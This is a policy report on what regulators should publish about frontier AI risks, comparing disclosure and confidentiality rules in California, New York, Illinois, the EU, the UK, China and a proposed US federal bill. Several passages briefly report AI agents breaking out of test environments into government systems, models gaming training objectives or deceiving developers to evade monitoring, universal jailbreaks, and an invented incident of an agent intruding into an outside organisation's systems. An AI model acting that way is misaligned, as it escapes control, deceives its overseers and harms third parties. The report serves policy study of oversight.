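# How Much of What Regulators Know About Frontier AI Risks Should Be Published

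## What regulators know about frontier AI models and who could be told

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived in AGORA), which sixteen companies signed in May 2024, define frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Lawmakers need something they can measure, and usually use the amount of computation that went into training. President Biden's executive order on AI set its initial reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and at 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024).

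Developers, the companies that train these models, now give governments written risk assessments, test results and notices of incidents, partly by choice and partly because laws in California, New York and the European Union require it. Much of this material is never published. The officials who hold it have to decide what to release, to whom and in how much detail, and outsiders have to judge whether they decided well. Publication can expose a careless company or a passive regulator, but it can also help an attacker or give a competitor the results of years of work.

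Governments ask about these models because some of their possible harms are very large. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons. The committee also points to recent incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, broke out of test environments and got into government systems. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting difficulty as an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules and one that waits may leave society open to serious harm. California's frontier AI law, which the study is meant to help implement, is an attempt to ease this dilemma by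 producing more evidence.

### Why developers know more than governments

A developer knows how it trained a model, runs most of the tests on it, and usually uses it internally before anyone outside the company sees it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced capabilities for cyberattack. Staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Some models may never be released, so no launch would prompt outside testing of them. It is hard to establish how much more capable internal models are than public ones today. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some unreleased models are far more capable, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies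 as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

Outsiders given access to a company's systems can find problems the company missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. He had Anthropic's permission, and public bodies often depend on companies' permission too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models without legal powers, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to models before release or news of incidents. Its American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center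 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Neither body is legally a regulator, but this report uses "regulator" for both because they hold the same kind of information as regulators and face the same decision about releasing it.

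A regulator's file therefore consists largely of a company's account of itself. Kolt and colleagues count inaccurate or incomplete reporting, deliberate or not, among the main obstacles to a useful reporting system. Regulators also have no settled method for checking a company's conclusions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on the best way to model the risks of frontier AI, so regulators have to work with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. An official who publishes from such a file may be releasing claims that nobody in government has verified, and readers may well take them for the government's own.

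### What a regulator's file can hold

The central document is usually a risk report, a developer's assessment of the severe harms a model could cause and the safeguards against them. Delaney and colleagues propose a template for reports on models in internal use. It covers two dangers, an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals the model, and examines the means, motive and opportunity for each. For the misbehaving system, evidence on means includes tests of its skill at software engineering and AI research. Evidence on motive includes cases in which the model gamed its training objective, and evidence on opportunity includes its permissions and the monitoring around it.

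The report is based on test results, and their sensitivity depends a good deal on how detailed they are. The finding that a model gives an untrained person real help with a dangerous pathogen fits in one sentence, but the record that supports it can be far more sensitive. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report biosecurity information including the test methods, any specialised biological tools connected to the model, and evidence of whether it can identify the most hazardous and accessible agents or explain how to make one.

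Descriptions of safeguards and security raise a similar problem, because describing the defences also reveals their limits. Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use it as a roadmap. They consider the material on misbehaving AI more suitable for a public summary.

Charnock and colleagues list what a developer could disclose about its internal use of AI models: the tasks it gives them, how long they run without human steering (seconds or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer might withhold these facts for reasons unrelated to safety, since they could reveal how the company works to competitors, or reveal to everyone that human oversight is thin. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving high-level summaries to the public and details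 to regulators, but concede that this cannot fully protect a developer's reputation if the practice itself is worrying.

Incident notices record what has gone wrong and, in a good reporting system, near misses. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still describes companies as deciding how, when and what to report after AI "breakouts". Regulators also learn about incidents by questioning companies. In November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

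The regulator writes the rest of the file itself: the capability level at which it will act, the tests it relies on, and its decisions about particular models, with its reasons. These documents concern the use of public power, so the case for keeping them secret differs from the case for protecting a company's information. No developer owns a government's threshold, so commercial secrecy does not justify withholding it. A danger to the public might, if the threshold describes a hazardous biological task in detail, and a regulator may also worry that developers will aim for just below the threshold. But secrecy makes it harder to hold the regulator to account. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that decisions about the risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, and Parliament can hardly question a criterion it has never seen.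 Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice made the same demand for the United States when he told the Associated Press that such decisions should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". In practice, the regulator's information is hard to separate from the company's. A decision about a model will normally cite the developer's evidence, so the reasons for it may appear alongside the company's secrets.

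### Who could be told

The narrowest option is to keep a document within the agency that received it. Kolt and colleagues would allow developers to tell only some government bodies about dangerous capabilities. They ask that any public body receiving this information be able to protect it, understand it, and act on it independently.

Regulators could also share what they know with other agencies. A biosecurity agency may be better able to interpret biological test results than the regulator that received them, and several American states now have an interest in the same safety reports. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the states could share these reports securely through a platform financial regulators already use.

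Allied governments are in a weaker position because the developers of most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the legal reach of a country such as the UK. An ally depends on what a company volunteers or what the company's home government chooses to share.

Legislators need information to supervise the regulator, and they do not always get it. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the American testing centre had stopped publishing its reports. Outside experts can supply knowledge that officials lack. To receive sensitive details, they may need a security clearance, which is a government's formal permission to see restricted information, but a general briefing requires less vetting. On 16 November 2026, the EU's AI Office, which supervises frontier developers, presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act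 Advisory Forum, which has commercial and non-commercial members.

If other developers are told about a flaw that a rival has found, they can fix it in their own similar models, but they would also profit most from the rival's commercial details. The general public is the widest audience and includes researchers, journalists and customers, as well as anyone who intends harm. Disclosure to the public is also harder to stop than briefings to a committee, because a regulator cannot withdraw a published document from people who have already copied it.

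Tiered disclosure means giving these audiences different levels of detail about the same matter. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured sharing broad insights from risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and numerical estimates for trusted technical bodies. Access would depend on a reader's clearance or legal mandate.

Arguments about where to draw these lines use four terms. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as a working recipe for a pathogen. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A freedom-of-information law, such as the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in the United States, lets anyone request government records, subject to listed exemptions. Classified information is information that a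 government has formally restricted to people with clearance on national-security grounds. A document can be hazardous without being classified, and a trade secret may be useless to an attacker.

### Two early answers from 2024

Kolt and colleagues, a group from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, proposed one of the first detailed schemes for deciding who should receive information about frontier AI models. They wanted reporting to make risks better known, push developers towards safer practice and show governments what they might have to regulate. The scheme does not include the general public among the recipients. Information about how a developer builds and deploys its models would go only to government, while information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own.

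The scheme sorts information more by commercial sensitivity than by danger. In its biosecurity appendix, a general evaluation of a model's skill in biology goes only to government, while the results of tests for dangerous biological capabilities also go to experts and competing developers. The scheme relies on strict information security to contain the hazard. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, because a technique for making a model behave safely is both a safeguard and a valuable part of how the company builds it.

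The Seoul commitments put more emphasis on informing the public. In one of them, as AGORA reproduces it, companies promise public transparency about how they assess and manage risk, unless publication would increase the risk or reveal commercially sensitive material to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Trusted actors, including the companies' home governments, should still receive the details that the public does not. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "disproportionate" applies to both exceptions. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk justifies withholding information. If it applies to both, a small increase in risk could be worth accepting for a large public benefit.

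Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applies the commitment to specific facts that a company knows before it trains a model. His answer is fairly definite where publication could help an attacker. The company should tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which security level it has reached and by what measures. He is less definite about commercially sensitive information. For five kinds, including training dates and the amount of computation, he sets out what competitors would learn and what society would gain, and concludes that the two must be weighed, but he does not say which outweighs the other. Officials applying a principle of proportion would still have to make that comparison case by case.

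The commitments are also voluntary promises by companies about their own publications. They contain no rules for what a government should do with the reports it obtains, or with the thresholds and decisions it writes itself.

### An invented file: Model M

The following file is invented, as are the model, its developer and the regulator that holds it. It contains seven items:

1. An overall risk finding, a short statement of how serious the model's risks are once its safeguards are taken into account.
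2. A biological test result, together with the detailed record of the test: the questions, the model's answers and the experts' assessment of them.
3. A description of a training method that the developer's competitors do not have.
4. The capability threshold at which the regulator acts.
5. A critical report by a third-party evaluator, a body independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims.
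6. Incident counts from four developers, covering the same period.
7. An account of one incident in which an agent running on Model M entered the computer system of an outside organisation.

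## What present laws publish and what they keep confidential

Legislatures have already decided whether to publish much of what is in a file like the hypothetical one on Model M. The laws now in force mostly require the developer to publish a general account of its risks and safeguards, and let the government keep confidential the more revealing documents it receives. They give less guidance on documents the government writes itself, and officials have the most discretion over those.

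### California: what the developer must publish

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. He had earlier vetoed a more demanding predecessor, SB 1047. After the veto, he convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy first outlined the approach that Singer, Bateman and colleagues call "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, but they must disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

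The California Legislature argued for transparency in the findings that open the bill. It said that companies study the effects of their technology internally, and that the public would have more reason to trust the technology if people knew more about what the models can do. It added that openness can improve accountability and competition. The findings cite no evidence for these benefits. The major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but the Legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

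Section 22757.12(a) applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, secures its unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

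Section 22757.12(c) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model. The report must give basic details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

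The company writes these summaries itself, and the law sets no minimum level of detail. The company must disclose how far evaluators were involved, but the law does not expressly require it to publish their reports. Section 22757.12(e) gives readers some protection by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

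California's SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model used only inside the company, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, section 22757.12(d) requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the law's confidential reports. They must send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what developers should disclose about internal use. The state could therefore receive a few uninformative paragraphs about a company's most capable model, while the public would see only the general approach described in the company's framework.

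### Redactions in California

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

The developer doesn't have to send the text it redacts to the state, and the California Legislature did not create a procedure for readers or the Office of Emergency Services to contest a redaction. Any check would come through section 22757.15, which allows the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. A report with unjustified redactions is arguably not compliant, and the retained text would be the obvious evidence. But the Attorney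 General would first have to suspect, from the redacted version alone, that the company had removed too much.

Federal contracts can create another gap. Under its section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore override a duty to publish, at least for matters the contract covers.

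### What the Office of Emergency Services may release

Under section 22757.13(f), the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law, does not apply to incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, or reports from employees who raise concerns. The state constitution requires legislators to justify any such limit on public access. In section 6 of the bill, they did so by saying that the documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That reason is unrelated to trade secrets, and it fits some of the documents much better than others, because the exemption fully covers even reports that would be harmless to publish.

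An exemption means that the Office need not release a document on request. Whether it could still choose to release one seems to depend on the document. Section 22757.13(b)(2) requires the Office to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, which rules out publication. Incident reports have no such limit. Section 22757.13(e) lets the Office or the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

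That list of recipients doesn't include the public. A cautious official would take the list as complete. Another could argue that it only governs transfers of whole reports between public bodies, and that the Office may still issue its own statement about an incident. The text doesn't settle which reading is right, and this could matter a good deal in an emergency, so the Office would do well to decide beforehand.

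The exemption also covers only material the Office receives from companies and their employees. The Office's own criteria for judging incidents, its instructions to staff and its records of how it responded fall under the ordinary rules of the Public Records Act, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court. The Office may still have to remove passages that repeat the contents of an exempt report.

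California's SB 53 protects some employees' disclosures to the authorities, but not to the press or the general public. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which the bill added, covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law.

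Section 22757.13(g) requires the Office to produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and section 22757.14(d) requires the Attorney General to produce one about employees' reports. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few large developers, even aggregated information may identify a company. The reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. The law doesn't separately require them to be posted online, but the exemption for incoming reports doesn't cover them. The duty begins on 1 January 2027, so neither report was due at the start of December 2026, and the law sets no deadline for the first reports.

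Future incident notices may not reach California. Sections 22757.13(h) and (i) allow the Office to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, even if it requires no report to the state. If the Office did this, developers could comply with the federal rule instead. Federal law would then determine what the public could obtain, and California's annual totals could miss incidents that companies reported only to the federal government.

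Singer, Bateman and colleagues think California still has to choose how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. They also think it will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They say SB 53 empowers the government to verify companies' claims, but the statute's text only partly supports this. It gives the state summaries, incident reports and the power to sue, but no general right to inspect a company's records or test its models. The group includes people with inside knowledge and with interests in the outcome. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

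A Californian regulator would hold little of the material in the invented file on Model M. If the developer is large and sells access to the model, it would publish the overall risk finding and the biological test result in summary, but could keep the detailed test record to itself. No provision would require it to reveal its training method. California sets no capability threshold, so the developer would set its own and describe it in its framework. Readers would learn that an outside evaluator had taken part but might never see the critical report.

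The state might not learn of the agent's intrusion into another organisation's computer either. Under section 22757.11(d), loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An intrusion that hurt nobody and involved no such deception would be missing from both the file and the annual totals.

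### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Charnock and colleagues classify the Act's periodic reports on internal use, like California's, as private reports to a regulator.

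Illinois SB 315 requires an audit, which SB 53 does not. It is harder to decide whether to publish an audit report than a developer's summary, because the report combines an outsider's judgement with the company's secrets. An auditor writing only for the regulator can be frank and specific, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act on bad news. Publishing the report gives both the developer and the auditor a reason to settle on mild wording.

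Each state has its own freedom-of-information law, and officials in New York or Illinois can't use California's exemptions. The similarities between the three AI laws are therefore a poor guide to how any single records request will be decided.

### The European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the confidentiality of information they obtain in doing so, including trade secrets, source code and matters of public and national security. An official at the AI Office must therefore by default keep a company's documents confidential, whereas California's exemption for incident reports only removes a duty to disclose them.

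Most of the detail on frontier models is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office full model reports. Charnock and colleagues quote Measure 7.1, under which a report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They find that the Code, like SB 53, does not specify what the public should learn about internal use.

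The code also calls for developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models). Developers can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The condition that publication be necessary gives European readers a weaker claim to risk information than Californian readers have. A large developer in California must publish a risk summary whenever it deploys a new model, whether or not anyone can show a need for it. In Europe, the developer can first ask whether publication is necessary, and it has an interest in the answer. But the European regulator gets a fuller report than Californian officials, who receive summaries of assessments of internal use and, for deployed models, see the same information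 as the public.

Outsiders can also request documents from the Commission under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access to documents, which covers papers the Commission received from companies as well as those it wrote. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A requester can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court.

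Someone who requests the model report on a widely used system could argue that the public interest outweighs the developer's commercial interest. That argument would not work for the hazardous passages, because the public security exception allows no such balancing. The Commission would probably also cite Article 78 to argue for presuming that the whole report is confidential. EU courts have accepted such general presumptions for other regulatory files, including merger files, so the requester would start at a disadvantage.

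### The United Kingdom and China

Britain has no frontier AI statute, so no law specifies what a file on a model should contain. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legislation in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten weaknesses, including the lack of a legal power to access models, independent verification of developers' claims, and mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. Former employees told the committee about contractual restrictions that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

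According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that can require independent verification and halt unsafe work. The institute would supply technical evidence for ministers' decisions.

Another Commons committee had already raised concerns about access in May 2024. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* cited suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's justification. There was no legal power to demand access, so publicity was one of the few sanctions available.

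The institute does publish some of what it learns. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes its first Frontier AI Trends report, which found that the safeguards of every system the institute tested could be bypassed in some way. But over several generations of models, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's safety rules, grew from minutes to several hours.

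Ministers can also disclose the institute's advice when they choose. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a committee of MPs parts of a letter from the institute. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. No frontier AI law obliged Burnham to reveal this, and a different prime minister could have kept the letter confidential. He told the MPs that he wanted international agreement that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.

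The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives outsiders a more regular route to information, because the institute belongs to a government department. The Act exempts information that someone outside government supplied in confidence. Officials can also withhold commercially sensitive information, but only after weighing the public interest. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement therefore strengthens the case for withholding what the developer hands over. It protects the institute's own test results less, because no outsider supplied them, although they may reveal information that the developer did supply. The Act has a separate exemption for national security. A requester can take a refusal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

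In China, companies report to the state, and the state publishes little of what they file. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration publishes lists of services that have completed the process, but not the assessments, so readers can learn that a service passed but not which tests it took or how close it came to failing. The filing system also focuses largely on prohibited content, so a completed filing reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. China's rules on open government information allow people to request official records, with exceptions for state secrets and, in most cases, trade secrets.

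### The federal bill in the United States

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would go further than SB 53 in several respects, but it has not become law. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, with the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan first among the sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of most of the reporting.

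Like SB 53, the bill requires published frameworks, transparency reports, confidential incident notices and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Its definition of an incident is wider, because under section 2(7) a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. The intrusion in the invented Model M file would therefore be much more likely to reach the regulator. Section 4(l) would require an annual report of anonymised totals to Congress and the President, with the first due by 1 January 2028.

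The redaction rules in section 4(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill differ from those in California's SB 53 in two ways. First, they add a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction, a phrase that could cover almost any description of a safeguard, including those that outside experts would most want to check. Second, a developer that redacts a document must send the full version to the Under Secretary, so someone in government could compare the two, which SB 53 does not provide for. Under section 4(d)(3), a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, can also postpone its public report until it deploys the model more openly, provided that the Under Secretary gets the report on time.

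The biggest addition is that developers must publish outsiders' findings. Section 4(c) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Section 5 would make those with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. In both cases, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the evaluator in the invented Model M file were a licensed verification organisation, the public would see its criticisms, except passages the developer could justify removing.

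The audit rules are untidily drafted. Sections 4(c)(4) and 4(c)(5) give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted copy of the compliance audit, but section 4(f) requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Section 5(n) is clearer about the verification reports, allowing both officials to see the full text and the supporting material on request.

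Under section 5(j)(2) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can also ask for a review if a redaction in those verification reports seems too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction meets the standard in section 5(m), which permits removals only as far as reasonably necessary. Journalists, researchers and competitors cannot start a review, but they could write to a state attorney general who can. The review does not cover frameworks, transparency reports or compliance audits, though section 3(e) would allow the Under Secretary to write rules on redactions in those documents too.

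Section 5(r) exempts the verification reports and their supporting materials from FOIA. The bill has no matching exemption for the incident notices and internal-use summaries that companies would file under section 4. It restricts access to staff who need the information, but a requester could still ask for the documents, and to withhold them the government would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as those for confidential business information and properly classified material. This may be an oversight. If the omission survived into law, a federal court could have to decide whether an individual incident notice was confidential, which California's exemption avoids.

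Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would allow the government to order a model suspended or restricted because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which SB 53 does not provide for. The Secretary of Commerce would have to publish each final order, justifying any redactions, as well as renewals and decisions to lift an order. Provisional orders, which can last up to 45 days, would not have to be published, but congressional committees would receive them within three days. Legislators might therefore know for more than a month that the government had stopped a model as an imminent danger while its users did not.

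If the bill passed as introduced, section 9 would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, but their states would lose much of their power to require anything more.

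Trahan was reworking the bill in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state could then keep a stricter publication rule, so the state laws would be more than a temporary arrangement. The new version would also widen the duty to report incidents and subject developers to new audits and disclosure duties over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build further AI models largely without people. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill provides no legal basis for withholding or releasing information unless Congress passes it.

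### The regimes compared

| Regime | What is public | What only the regulator sees | Who may redact | Who can challenge a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois have similar frameworks) | Developers' frameworks; a transparency report for each deployed model; annual totals from 2027 | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, employees' reports; some may go to other public bodies | The developer, with a justification | Developer's redactions: only the Attorney General, by suing for a penalty. State records: any requester, in court, but the reports themselves are exempt |
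| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Full model reports | The developer in its summaries; the Commission in documents it releases | Any eligible requester, through the Commission, then the Ombudsman or the General Court |
| United Kingdom, voluntary agreements | What the AI Security Institute, ministers or developers choose to publish | Test results and company material that the institute does not publish | The department, under freedom-of-information exemptions | Any requester, through the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |
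| China, filing system | Lists of services that have completed filing | Security assessments | The authorities | A requester under the open-information rules, with exceptions for state and trade secrets |
| United States, FRONTIER Act as introduced (not law) | Frameworks, transparency reports, redacted audits and verification reports, final emergency orders | Incident notices, summaries of risk from internal use, full verification reports | The developer, with a justification; the Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | Redactions in verification reports: federal officials and participating state attorneys general. Incident notices: any requester, under FOIA |

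## What publication is meant to achieve and the evidence that it does

All of these laws are based on the assumption that publishing risk information does some good. The California Legislature's appeal to accountability, competition and trust closely follows a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on case studies from consumer products and the energy industry. These three terms cover at least four separate benefits, each of which depends on someone outside the government using the information in a particular way.

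### Four benefits and how they come about

Outsiders may find errors in a risk finding because they have no stake in a launch date, and some of them know more about, say, virology than the developer's or regulator's staff. To find and correct those errors, they need details such as the test questions, the number of attempts and the comparison group, not just the conclusion.

Developers may also behave better when buyers, investors and rivals can see the results. Jin and Leslie explain the mechanism in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, using restaurants as an example. Diners can't inspect a kitchen, so a clean restaurant may earn no more than a dirty one and has little reason to spend money on hygiene. Once diners can see a hygiene grade, cleanliness affects sales. A bank choosing between two AI models might likewise pay more for the one with better safeguards, and investors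 might ask about a bad result.

The comparison with restaurants is imperfect because someone who eats in a dirty restaurant bears much of the risk, whereas a company that buys a model with poor safeguards against weapons misuse bears very little of it. Some customers may prefer such a model because it refuses fewer requests. Buyers are therefore more likely to punish unreliability or weak data security than a small chance of catastrophe.

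Publication can also make a regulator harder to capture or to use for favours. If its decisions are public, outsiders can compare how it treated two developers with similar test results. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's summary of this argument: publicity "is taken to deter corruption and poor performance". John Stuart Mill thought publicity had this effect even when the public could not judge the matter well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Publicity* (2005), he argued that officials who expect to account for a decision must work out beforehand what they will say.

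Openness can also help special interests. The Independent Institute's review of Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* accepts that transparency may inhibit capture but also describes its drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lobbyists can use open votes to pressure representatives. It also cites work by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage on central banks, where experts were less willing to disagree with a respected colleague if the minutes would be published. These objections apply mainly to publishing deliberations, and a regulator can publish a decision and its reasons without publishing all of its staff's arguments.

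The last benefit of publication is that it lets citizens consent to a risk or reject it. This argument doesn't depend on whether publication makes any model safer, so studies of disclosure cannot settle it.

### Consent and the publicity principle

A government that permits the release of a dangerous model exposes people, including those who will never use it, to a risk they did not choose. In a democracy they are entitled to accept or reject that risk, at least through their representatives, and they can't do so without knowing about it. On this view, the government owes them the information even if they do nothing with it.

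Immanuel Kant stated the best-known version of the principle behind this argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the general rule the actor is following is incompatible with being made public. The test is hypothetical, so an official can pass it without publishing anything, and passing it doesn't prove that the rule is just.

It is hard to say how generally to state the rule being tested. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a police raid on the mafia, publishing a rule that includes the date would defeat the rule, but publishing a rule that lets police keep such dates secret would not. Officials who can choose the wording can therefore use the test to justify almost any secret. The philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would frustrate a policy, this should count against the policy only when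 the people who would frustrate it have morally good grounds, which mafiosi avoiding arrest do not.

Jeremy Bentham defended publicity for its consequences, mainly as a protection against officials who misuse their power, and he would have suspended it where it helped an enemy. Henry Sidgwick, also a utilitarian, thought that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and that this doctrine should itself remain fairly secret.

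John Rawls argued that those who use political power should give reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* quotes his demand that public argument appeal to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". A regulator that defends its approval of a model by citing tests nobody else can see does not meet that demand.

In *Democratic Secrecy*, Dennis Thompson (1999) replies to such arguments that the conflict lies within democracy itself, because accountability requires publicity while some policies that citizens want would fail if the government carried them out in the open. He argues that secrecy can be justified either by necessity or by what he calls "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the decision to keep a secret is itself public and open to challenge.

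Necessity alone is a weak justification for secrecy, because the people who keep the secret usually decide what is necessary. The Blog of the APA (2026) gives the example of Poland, which refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. Polish leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia and considered helping the CIA necessary for security. Citizens who didn't know about the prisons could hardly dispute that judgement.

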